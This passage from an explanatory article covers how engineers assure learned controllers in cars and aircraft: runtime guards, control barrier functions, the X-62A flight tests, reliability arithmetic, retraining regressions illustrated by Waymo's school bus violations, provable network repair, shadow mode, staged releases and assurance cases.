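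Real tools do the same for every state and action in the model. In an experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With a shield, it scored well early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without one, it eventually scored reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. A shield can thus prevent many of the violations that a controller trained under a cost limit commits while learning.

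The guarantee depends on the model's probabilities. If the car in the example slides 30% of the time, driving on from three steps away carries a 9% risk instead of 1%, and the shield still allows it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by estimating a set of possible probabilities from data and guarding against all of them. Its guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the data improve. The model's size is another obstacle, since six variables with 100 values each produce a trillion states.

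### Limiting commands gradually

A guard that waits until the last moment and then brakes fully is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for the car behind. Control barrier functions let the guard intervene gradually. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x that is zero or positive when the machine is safe, and the guard allows a command u only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that command and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

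If we ignore the delay, h for the car can be d − v²/12, where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and v²/12 is the braking distance. The condition on the car's acceleration u is then u ≤ −6 + 6αh/v. With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the limits on u are as follows.

| Distance to the obstacle | h | What the guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| 93 metres | 60 metres | accelerating at up to 3 metres per second squared |
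| 73 metres | 40 metres | keeping speed, but not accelerating |
| 53 metres | 20 metres | braking at 3 metres per second squared or harder |
| 33 metres | 0 | braking at 6 metres per second squared |

The choice of h is the difficult part. If the engineers had used the distance alone, h would still be positive at 10 metres, where no brakes could prevent the collision. For an aircraft, a suitable formula is hard to find. Singletary and colleagues avoid this by having the guard continually simulate a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. They take h to be the smallest safety margin along that simulated path. The guard then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's,

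command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup,

where λ rises from almost 0 far from the limit to 1 at the limit.

### Flights of the X-62A

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested this guard on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight software. In 14 scenarios over five flights, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed above a floor of 18,700 feet, below a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and out of restricted airspace. It briefly exceeded the 4 g limit on acceleration by a fraction of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model. When the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down, and the guard began to act well before the aircraft reached the floor.

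The scenarios were not a random sample of what the guard would face in service. Even if they had been, 14 successes out of 14 could still come from a guard that fails up to 19% of the time. The flights also did not test the guard with a neural network, though *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already put a related guard around a learned controller in a simulation of the X-62A.

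Learned controllers flew a real aircraft in 21 test flights of one military programme between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The flights led up to mock dogfights with a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Over these flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. In April 2026, an AI agent using live infrared data flew 27 intercepts in eight flights (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*). A parallel project tested updated rules for keeping such agents within limits set by the operator.

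These flights show that learned controllers can fly a fighter under supervision, but 21 flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even with no failures, they would be compatible with a failure on 13% of flights. In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, the head of the Test Pilot School, said there was no pathway for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024).

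### How much a guard adds to reliability

The car fails only if the planner gives a dangerous command and the guard doesn't stop it. Engineers call each dangerous command a demand on the guard, so

system failure rate = rate of demands × chance that the guard fails on a demand.

If the planner would drive past one bus in 1,000 and the guard fails on one demand in 1,000, the car passes one bus in a million.

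Testers have to measure the guard's failure rate in situations where the planner fails. Fog may cause both to fail, just as it can with two vision networks, so testers can't use the guard's results from ordinary approaches. If the planner fails once in 1,000 approaches, they need about 3 million approaches to get 3,000 real demands on the guard, which is as many approaches as they would need to test the whole car as a single system.

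Testers can create demands on the guard artificially. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a safety study for a proposed flight test with a neural network, describes a plan to test the guard with a scripted controller as well as with the network. The pilot who attacked the limits in the X-62A had a similar role. But such demands may differ from those that the network's mistakes would produce.

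*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its makers had to show that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect".

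For the car, p_A is the probability that the planner fails at a given bus, and p_B is the probability that the guard contains any fault that could make it miss a demand. A guard without such a fault stops the car every time. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that a guard with one fails whenever the planner does. The car can therefore pass a bus only if the planner fails and the guard has a fault, which has a probability of at most p_A × p_B. The probabilities can be multiplied because the guard's design is fixed before the car sets out, so conditions such as fog, which can make both systems fail at the same bus, don't affect whether the design contains a fault.

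If the planner fails at one bus in 1,000 and engineers are 99% confident that the guard is perfect, the car passes at most one bus in 100,000. Engineers get that 99% confidence by studying the guard's simple design, perhaps with a formal proof, so they don't have to collect data from thousands of demands.

Some doubts affect both parts at once, such as whether the engineers understood the requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term C for these and suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible, cautious value. The total in the example is then about two in 100,000. Reducing the chance that the guard is imperfect from 1% to 0.1% would only lower this to 1.1 in 100,000, so beyond a certain point it is more useful to look for shared causes. For a guard on a car, these include a distance sensor that both parts use.

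Engineers can claim perfection for a few lines of code that compare a distance with 37 metres, but not for a vision network already known to mislabel some images, because a single observed failure disproves the claim. Littlewood and Rushby apply perfection only to the check itself. The checked quantity matches the real danger better in some cases than in others, so engineers have to measure the mismatch as a failure rate.

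### The cost of needless interventions

On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified, but that the specified limit was a poor indicator of a fault.

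Suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent monitor measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded the monitor's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and probably with few false alarms.

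Suppose a car's guard is needed once in a million miles and brakes needlessly once in 10,000. It then makes 100 needless emergency stops for every useful one. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the guard is still worthwhile, but it wouldn't be if it braked needlessly more than once in 1,000 miles. Stopping can also create hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency services.

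A guard can also make the planner drive worse. If a safe manoeuvre would trigger emergency braking, the planner has to choose a poorer one. Bansal and colleagues reduce this problem by having the guard first send the limit back to the learned controller, which then makes a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the guard takes over.

### When the guard has to recognise a bus

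The main objection to guards is that some of them need learned perception themselves. A guard that keeps a drone inside a permitted area can use ordinary satellite navigation. The 37-metre guard can use a radar or laser scanner, since it only has to detect something solid ahead. But a guard that makes a car stop for a school bus in the next lane must recognise the bus and its flashing lights. No simple sensor can do this, so the guard needs a learned vision component, the kind of component engineers wanted to guard against.

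A guard that uses the planner's own list of objects provides no protection when the vision component leaves the bus off that list. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish systems whose guards depend on learned perception from systems whose guards contain no learned parts, and engineers can assure only the latter by conventional means.

Conventional guards cover only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, many of which don't involve hitting something ahead. They also report tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

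The same problem affects detectors meant to notice when a car has left its operational design domain. Some conditions are easy to check with a map, a clock or a thermometer, but "clear view" is not. A novelty detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, is usually a learned component too. The National Academies note that designers find it hard to anticipate how novelty will arise, and that researchers still need benchmark data for both kinds of detector. False alarms are also a problem, because a detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in 1,000 raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. To average no more than one false alarm in 100 hours, it can wrongly flag at most one image in 3.6 million.

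### Reducing the guard's dependence on learned perception

Engineers can give the guard different sensors and a simpler task. In the design that Bansal and colleagues build on, the guard finds obstacles with a laser and a geometric method that has no learned parts. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. If k were 0.02 and b 0.2 metres, the guard would detect a child one metre tall from 40 metres away, which is just far enough for the car to stop from 20 metres a second. For an object 60 centimetres tall, the distance falls to 20 metres and the highest safe speed to about 14 metres a second. The guarantee covers detecting an obstacle but not identifying it, so the guard would stop the car from hitting the bus but not from passing it.

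Different sensors help only if the software combines them well. Before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the software switched between labels such as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" as it prioritised one sensor's result over another's, and never determined where she was going. A guard that braked for any solid object in the car's path would not have needed to classify her.

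Another option is to narrow the operational design domain (ODD) until a conventional guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle on its own isolated track, or dividing driving into "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. In slow traffic, the guard could be radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it could be a longer-range camera system that has no learned parts and reduces speed. Satellite navigation and a clock would be enough to keep a delivery company's cars off school bus routes. But the car still needs a way to detect which micro-ODD it is in, and engineers must be able to assure that detector.

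Guards can also be layered, as in nuclear power stations. An operating system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. In a car, a separately trained safety system could sit between the planner and a conventional emergency brake. If the planner identified an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency brake would treat the box as an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. The middle layer would also register only an obstruction, but it could change lanes before the emergency brake was needed. Engineers need only modest confidence in this layer because it is there to make emergency stops rare, while the conventional brake still provides the guarantee.

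It also helps if a simple program can check a component's outputs. A planner's proposed path is easy to check against a list of obstacles. Perception is harder to check, but Bloomfield and Rushby describe a design in which the car's model of its surroundings continually predicts what the sensors will record next. If a tracked vehicle suddenly disappears, the prediction fails, and the software can assess whether an unrecognised object is blocking the view, such as a white lorry against clouds. The car can slow down or change lanes in the meantime. This check works for objects already in the model. If the vision component misclassified a school bus as a parked lorry from the start, the predictions may still be accurate, in which case the check won't raise an alarm.

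### How much to trust the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the dependability perspective. In its pure form, it gives learned components no credit in the safety argument and relies on guards that engineers can fully understand. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which aims to assure the learned components themselves through careful training, testing, analysis and internal safeguards.

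The case for dependability is that its guarantee doesn't require anyone to explain a neural network, and it still holds after developers retrain the network, as long as the guard and the machine stay the same. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that work on trustworthiness often fails to assess realistically how much harm a system could do and how much confidence is needed. The case for trustworthiness is that simple guards miss many hazards and react late and crudely, while better perception could detect danger earlier and avoid it smoothly. If only learned perception can recognise a hazard, improving that perception may be the only option. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives and a continuum between them.

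A car needs both a conventional guard and more reliable learned components. Suppose the guard can handle 90% of the situations in which the planner would fail. Even if it never fails in those, it reduces the car's failure rate only tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. To reach one in a million, developers must also make the learned components 100 times more reliable in the situations the guard doesn't cover, such as a stopped school bus in the next lane.

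## Checking that retraining removed a known hazard and broke nothing else

If a car drives past stopped school buses and no guard can prevent it, its developers have to change the learned components and then show that the new version stops for buses and does everything else at least as safely as the old one. Engineers can show much of this for hand-written code by examining the change, but there is little to examine in a retrained network. They therefore need either new tests or a good reason to reuse the old results.

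### Repairs in written code

Suppose the hand-written planner ignores a bus at exactly 40 metres because a programmer typed `<` instead of `<=`. The fix adds one character. A reviewer can compare the two versions, confirm that nothing else differs, and find the other parts of the program that use the result of that line. Testers then add a test at 40.0 metres and repeat the old tests of the affected parts. They call this regression testing because it checks for behaviour that has got worse.

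If the planner has 2,000 tests and 150 of them involve the changed line or something that depends on it, the other 1,850 results remain valid because the code that produced them hasn't changed. Careful teams rerun all 2,000 anyway, since a reviewer may miss a dependency and programmers sometimes make bad repairs.

### Why retraining can change anything

A much simplified vision component shows how retraining a network can fix one error and cause another. It scores each object as w₁ × yellow + w₂ × flashing, where the inputs measure how much yellow and how much flashing light the images contain, and it reports a stopped school bus if the score is above 1. With w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.5, a bus that measures 1 on both inputs scores 0.9, so the component misses it. Training on this bus raises both weights, say by 0.2 each, and the bus then scores 1.3. But a big yellow lorry parked with its lights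 off, which measures 2 on yellow and 0 on flashing, goes from 0.8 to 1.2, so the car will now stop and wait for the lorry to leave.

In a real network, training adjusts millions of weights, most of which affect the answers for many kinds of scene. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs together, so when developers add one, remove one or change how often its values occur, training may give new weights to all the others. Changing the training settings or the choice of training data, as developers do when they add pictures of buses, may have the same effect.

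Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described an extreme case in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to a digit, then taught it to add two, and it soon lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which protects only the behaviour that those old examples exercise. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2017, which adds a penalty to the training error:

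(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier answers depended on that weight. A larger λ preserves more of the old behaviour but leaves training less freedom to correct the car's response to buses.

Forgetting can be hard to notice because average scores may rise while it happens. Suppose the old version handles 95% of 100,000 test scenes correctly and the new one 96%. The new version could have corrected 1,000 scenes and broken none, or corrected 3,000 and broken 2,000. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) calls the broken ones negative flips and reports them even when the new network was more accurate overall. Training the new network to imitate the old one where the old one was right reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

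### How many encounters confirm a repair

To show with 95% confidence that the car now passes fewer than one stopped bus in 2,000, testers need about 6,000 encounters without a failure (by the 3/p rule), or about 9,500 if the car fails once. At an hour per staged approach, 6,000 encounters would take one car more than eight months of round-the-clock testing.

A fleet can complete the required number of encounters faster. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). If that means 2,000, and all of them involve a stopped bus with its lights flashing, the fleet needs three weeks of term time to complete the required number without a failure. Somebody also has to check what the car did in each encounter.

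A clean run is harder to achieve than it sounds, even for a car that has improved a lot.

| True rate of passing buses after the repair | Chance of 6,000 encounters without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 27,000 | 80% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 90% |

A car three times better than the limit will therefore fail this test more often than it passes. If its developers retrain it and try again, the count restarts from zero. They also can't keep retraining until a version passes, because one may pass by luck. If they test five versions that are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 23%, compared with 5% for a single version.

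### Waymo's cars and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that was letting students off. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students, and along its left side past the extended stop arm. Waymo first said that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible (Reuters, quoted in The Autopian). NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of the incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

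Cameras on all 519 of the school district's buses in Austin, Texas, filmed 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers put the average at 1.5 a week. Five violations came after Waymo had written on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads while children travelled to and from school. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who headed NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether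 it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo kept its service running but filed a recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's account. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could drive on to clear the path if the software determined that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Earlier releases had the same feature without this problem, which appeared only with a release dated 20 August that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September.

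Sculley and colleagues warned about this kind of regression, although here the change and its effect were apparently in different parts of the system. Earlier tests of the priority-vehicle feature may have been sound, but they used the old predictions.

Waymo noticed the rise in such events through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and a safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October. Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation. The recall report does not give the number of encounters in that validation.

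### Learned or engineered?

The public record does not show whether the fault lay in learned or engineered behaviour. Waymo says it designed the priority-vehicle feature, but a designed feature can be hand-written code, a term in a reward or a set of training examples. A network is a natural choice for predicting road users' intentions, yet Waymo doesn't state whether the old method or the new one was learned. It describes the repair only by its effect, saying that the car no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The case is therefore good evidence that an update can create a hazard that is hard to remove, but not that retraining caused the hazard or failed to remove it.

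In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman speculates that the trouble may come from a major change to end-to-end learning, in which one network does most of the driving. He has stronger grounds for objecting that Waymo's explanation doesn't fit many of the videos, in which the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. The violation counts also give his objection some support. In the recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations, so at least seven have no published explanation.

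### After the fix

Waymo was still installing the fix when the five violations in the Austin letter happened, so they do not show that it failed. Later violations are better evidence of whether the fix worked. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reports that Austin had recorded its 20th violation by 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the city had counted 24 by mid-January.

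Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. In January the company claimed "material improvement". Austin counted five more violations in the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the expected number would be 12, and the chance of five or fewer would be 2%. But schools were closed for about three of those weeks, which lowers the expected number to about 7.5 and raises the chance to 24%. These counts show that the update did not remove the hazard, and although an improvement is plausible, they can't establish it.

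The comparison with human drivers is also hard to settle. Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars, so 24 violations is 12 per 100 cars, against roughly one per 100 human drivers. But robotaxis spend far more of the day on the road than private cars. If a Waymo car meets 12 times as many stopped buses as a typical driver, the rates per encounter are about the same. Neither Koopman nor Waymo gives the number of encounters.

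NHTSA had asked for that number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. It asked how often each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and what caused each incident. It also asked about every related software change since March 2020 and the role of remote assistants, the people a car can contact for advice.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in clear daylight. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car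 drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. On the facts so far, the car behaved correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. Training on more pictures of buses might make the network confident enough that the car does not request help. Otherwise, the repair may have to be a rule that the car stays put when its cameras show flashing lights, or better training for the assistants. Testing only the retrained network would miss this failure.

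On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the 2025 fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The incident rate could still have fallen. If the period after the fix is four times as long as the one before, it will contain twice as many incidents even at half the rate. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change in rate.

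Waymo replies that it has significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no school bus citations since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If that is right, it is much better evidence than anything from the previous winter. Schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and at its old rate Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in that time. At 2,000 encounters a week, 20 weeks without a violation would support a violation rate below one in 13,000 encounters. But citations are a weak test oracle, because many buses outside Austin may have no cameras. If only one violation in ten leads to a citation, the same record supports only a rate below one in 1,300. The record probably also covers several software versions.

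### What a new version can inherit

Developers would like to add the old version's record to the new one's. Let p_old be the rate at which the old version fails, and q the share of situations in which the new version fails although the old one would have succeeded. Then

p_new ≤ p_old + q.

This doesn't help with the repaired hazard, because p_old is the rate that was too high, so the repair needs new evidence. For everything else, the old record still applies to the extent that developers can show q is small.

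Showing that q is below one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 situations in which testers know how both versions behave and find no new failure. Testing the new version directly for the same rate also takes about 6,000, so the formula helps only if comparisons take less work than new tests, for example because they can use recordings. It doesn't help with claims about very rare events. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles provide a good deal of evidence about severe crashes in earlier releases, but to transfer a rate of a few deaths per 100 million miles to a new release, developers would have to bound q to the same precision.

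### More data and harder tests

In early December 2025 the Austin school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes. Two Waymo cars spent four hours there, and Waymo later said the work was to collect data on light patterns and conditions, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

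Such a session is a sensible way to get pictures of unfamiliar warning lights, but it is weak confirmation that retraining has removed the hazard. If each car made one approach every two minutes, four hours would give 240 approaches, and 240 without a failure would support only a claim that the failure rate is below one in 80. A car park also lacks oncoming traffic, side streets and the priority vehicles that featured in Waymo's explanation. The retraining that follows can change any behaviour, so collecting data does not by itself justify reusing any earlier evidence.

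In counterexample-guided retraining, developers choose new training data by searching for failures. A search program finds scenes in which the car passes the bus, and the developers add those scenes and variations of them to the training data. They then retrain and search again, repeating this until the search finds no more failures. This makes good use of expensive training data, and each failure becomes a permanent regression test.

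However, a network that has trained on a scene may handle only that scene. Developers can check for this by holding some failures back from training. If they find 100 failures, train on 80 and the new version passes the other 20, its failure rate on scenes of that type could still be as high as 14%. That figure applies to the scenes this search tends to find, so it doesn't measure how often the car will fail in traffic.

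Evidence from before retraining matters less when a verifier can repeat the whole check on the new network. A developer who retrains one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks can replace the old proofs by the end of the day. Developers of neural networks that process camera images can't do this, because they have no comparable set of properties to prove.

### Repairing a network with a proof

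Instead of retraining, developers can calculate a change to the weights that is certain to correct a given list of errors. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur showed how to do this for one layer at a time. They modify the network so that changing a layer's weights no longer changes which neurons are on or off. The outputs then depend linearly on those weights, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the smallest change that corrects every listed error, or show that no change to that layer can.

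In the example of the bus and the yellow lorry, the conditions could be that the bus scores at least 1.1 and the lorry at most 0.9:

w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1.1 and 2w₁ ≤ 0.9.

Leaving w₁ at 0.4 and raising w₂ from 0.5 to 0.7 satisfies both, because the bus then scores 1.1 and the lorry stays at 0.8. Unlike the retrained version, this version is proven to report the bus and ignore the lorry.

The proof covers only what is on the list. An ambulance that isn't on it, with no yellow (0) and bright flashing lights (1.5), goes from 0.75 to 1.05, so the car now treats it as a stopped school bus. If developers put every old test image on the list, all the old passes are certain to carry over, but the old statistical claim is not. Those images were a random sample when the testers first used them, but the repair has now been fitted to them, so the testers need a new sample to estimate how often it breaks scenes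 that aren't on the list.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li, 2022) describes a more local approach. It adds a small patch network that is active around the faulty input and fades out quickly beyond it. Where the patch has no effect, the network's output is unchanged, so the old evidence there remains valid, just as it does for unchanged code. This is the strongest argument for carrying evidence over, but a narrower patch corrects fewer buses, and a picture of the same bus a moment later may already lie outside the area where the patch is active.

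### Running the new version silently

Developers can also install the new version in the cars without letting it drive, which is called silent running or, often, shadow mode. The new version receives the live sensor data and calculates commands while the old version controls the car. A program compares the two sets of commands. If they differ in 2% of 6,000 bus encounters, people have to review only 120.

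If the old version got through an encounter safely and the new one would have given the same commands throughout, the new one would have got through it safely too, so the encounter can count as a success for both.

The argument holds only until the two versions first disagree. If the new version would have braked half a second later, nobody has the images the cameras would have taken from then on. Testers can simulate the rest of the encounter, but that evidence is only as good as the simulator. Commands such as steering angles also never match exactly, so testers have to decide how large a difference to ignore, and small differences can add up.

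Silent running looks well suited to catching a fault like the one in the August 2025 release, because one version would hold the car still behind flashing lights while the other would drive off. Testers would need enough buses, though. There were 1.5 violations a week in Austin and 2,000 encounters a week across the whole fleet, which suggests a rate of at least one violation in 1,300 encounters. At that rate, testers would need up to 4,000 silent encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, or up to two weeks of fleet driving in term time. In July, when American schools are closed, the fleet would meet almost no stopped school buses. The release is dated the day after Austin's school year began, but Waymo has not said how it tested the release, so it is unclear whether the summer holidays played any part.

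### Releasing it in stages

In a staged release, a few cars get the new version first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a serious regression. It also allows a fair comparison, because cars with the old and new versions drive the same streets in the same weeks.

A staged release can confirm very little about a rare hazard in a short time. At 2,000 encounters a week, a fleet that switches to the new version evenly over 12 days, as Waymo's roughly did in November 2025, gives that version about 1,700 encounters during the switch. Even if all of them go well, they support only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 570. If 5% of the cars run the new version, they need 60 weeks of term time to reach 6,000 encounters.

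Results carry over in full from one stage to the next because the software is the same, as long as the later cars drive in similar conditions. But a clean record alone gives only an even chance of another clean run of the same length, so developers should expand slowly, and they have to start again with each new release.

### Withdrawing the car from the hazard

Koopman argues that Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain early on, until it could show that its cars handled them. It could have avoided bus routes at school times, or treated every stopped school bus as if its lights were flashing. The December recall report describes the same update that Waymo had installed in November, so the update and the recall were a single attempt to fix the problem, though Koopman counts them as two failed attempts.

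Unlike retraining, his proposal only restricts where and when the car drives. The network stays the same, so the old evidence for the remaining roads and hours is still valid.

Waymo has since done this for a different hazard. In June 2026 it issued a recall because its cars could enter construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 more incidents with closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo issued another recall in November, but it may concern a different fault, so the later incidents don't prove that the June remedy failed. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. For now, the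 remedy in the November recall is software that keeps the cars off freeways.

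## Writing the assurance case and getting it accepted

Before a car carries passengers, or returns to roads it was withdrawn from, someone must decide that the evidence of its safety is good enough. With a learned controller, neither the test results nor the work on known hazards fully settles this. An assurance case combines both in one argument and states its assumptions.

### A short case for the school bus

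Suppose the makers claim that, on dry roads at up to 30 miles an hour, this release drives past at most one stopped school bus in 1,000. They might support the claim like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement is right | Review by schools, police and bus drivers | Children have finished crossing when the lights stop flashing | A slow child may still be in the road |
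| The team knows why the car might pass a bus | Hazard analysis, failure search, incident reports | Somebody thought of each cause | A cause missing from the list, such as unusual paint |
| The car passes at most one bus in 1,000 | 3,000 encounters without a failure | The encounters match real use, and reviewers notice every violation | Too few encounters in low sun |
| The car stays within its operational design domain | Map, speed limiter, rain sensor | The sensors notice every wet road | A road that is still wet after the rain has stopped |
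| If the car passes a bus, it brakes for anyone in its lane | Analysis and tests of a conventional runtime guard | Enough grip and enough distance | A child who steps out just ahead of the car |
| The company will notice if violations increase | Recordings from the fleet, reports from school districts | Somebody checks them | Several weeks of violations before anyone acts |

Only the encounters in the third row give a failure rate, and that evidence no longer applies once the makers retrain the car's controller. The list of causes is the hardest part to defend because it may be incomplete. If the encounters are a random sample of real use, they partly make up for this because they can include causes nobody listed.

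*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper, points out that safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims, so decision-makers must still ask how likely those claims are to be true. It favours expressing confidence as a probability, partly so that developers can see which doubts matter most.

Suppose the assessors take the 3,000 clean encounters as grounds to be 95% sure of the rate. They are also 90% sure that the encounters match real use and 95% sure that reviewers catch every violation. Even if these doubts are not independent, the assessors can be at least 95 + 90 + 95 − 200 = 80% sure of the claim. Doubling the tests to 6,000 would raise this minimum only to about 85%. Becoming 99% sure that the encounters match real use would raise it to 89%, so the makers would do better to study where and when their cars meet buses.

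How much the other 20% matters depends on how badly the car would behave if the claim were false. If the assessors assumed that it would then drive past every bus, they would put the chance of it driving past the next one at 0.8 × 1/1,000 + 0.2 × 1, or about 20%. That is far too pessimistic for a car that has stopped 3,000 times in a row. If the makers can show that the rate would still be no worse than one in 100, the figure falls to 0.8/1,000 + 0.2/100, or about 3 in 1,000, which is still three times the claimed rate. To justify one in 1,000 with the doubts included, the makers need to test for a stricter rate or remove some of the doubts.

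### AMLAS, stage by stage

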